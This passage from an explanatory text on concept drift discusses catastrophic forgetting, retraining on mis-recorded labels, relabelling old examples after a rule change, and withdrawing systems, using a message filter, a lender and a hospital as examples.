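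Dropping old examples can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it had learned when it trains on new data. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one of four main challenges for models that keep learning. It could easily happen to the message filter. The Drift Detection Method would warn after about 260 new messages and signal drift after 540, leaving about 280 for training the new model. Only about 30 of these would be violations. A type of violation that occurs in one message per 1,000 would have about a three in four chance of being absent from the training messages, even though the new rule still bans it.

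One remedy is to replace only the outdated examples. *Holistic Continual Learning Under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that store some old examples and revisit them during training. When the appearance of a category changes, the method removes that category's stored examples and adds a small number of new ones, leaving the other categories alone. It matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch on newly labelled data, with far fewer labels and much less computing. The researchers simulated the changes in standard image collections, so the result doesn't cover a rewritten rule that makes some old examples of a category wrong and leaves others right.

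### Retraining on corrupted labels

Retraining can make a correct model wrong if the outcomes were recorded incorrectly. In the earlier example of payment relief, a model that correctly predicted 8% non-payment would appear to overestimate the risk, because the lender's files recorded only 2%. If the lender retrained the model on those files, it would start to underestimate the risk.

A detector that counts errors against those files could even trigger the retraining. The same could happen at a hospital that builds its labels from a retired diagnosis code. The old model's apparent error rate would rise, and each round of retraining would push its predictions closer to zero.

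A program can detect that its predictions and the recorded labels have diverged, but the divergence doesn't show which of them is wrong. Before retraining, someone should check a sample of recent labels against independent evidence, such as loan balances or laboratory results. Cabrera Martin and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that models which detect and correct their own problems remove the need for continuous human oversight.

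Retraining for a temporary change also calls for caution, because a model retrained during payment relief would be out of date again when normal reporting resumed. Operators who keep the earlier version can return to it.

### Relabelling old examples

When only the rule has changed, a team can keep its old inputs and correct their labels. This preserves rare cases that a short window of recent data would miss. The amount of work depends on whether the rule became narrower or broader. The new moderation rule is strictly narrower, so messages that were harmless before are still harmless, and annotators need to review only the 1,960 old violations. If the rule had become broader, they would have had to search the 8,040 harmless messages for new violations.

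Relabelling is impossible if the record lacks the information the new rule requires, as with the bank's old trucking loans. Similarly, a hospital can't calculate a new organ-failure score if it never took the required measurements.

Relabelling old data does harm when the world has changed but the labelling rule hasn't. If an infection has become resistant to a drug, marking last year's recoveries as failures would falsify correct records and remove the model's evidence that the drug once worked. Even when the definition has changed, the old labels are worth keeping for historical comparisons.

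### Withdrawing the system

A team can withdraw a system before it knows what has gone wrong, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Withdrawal doesn't require new labels, but staff need another way to do the work. It makes sense when the errors are serious and the organisation can't tolerate them for as long as a repair would take.

Accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to turn the message filter off. Under the narrower rule, the filter is no more accurate than one that flags nothing. Turning it off would spare 1,000 harmless messages per 10,000 but would also let through 1,000 violations that it catches. If no one reviews the flagged messages, turning the filter off is better only when wrongly flagging a message does more harm than missing a violation. If human moderators review them, a wrong flag takes a few seconds of their time, and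 the platform would probably do better to keep the filter running while it collects new labels.
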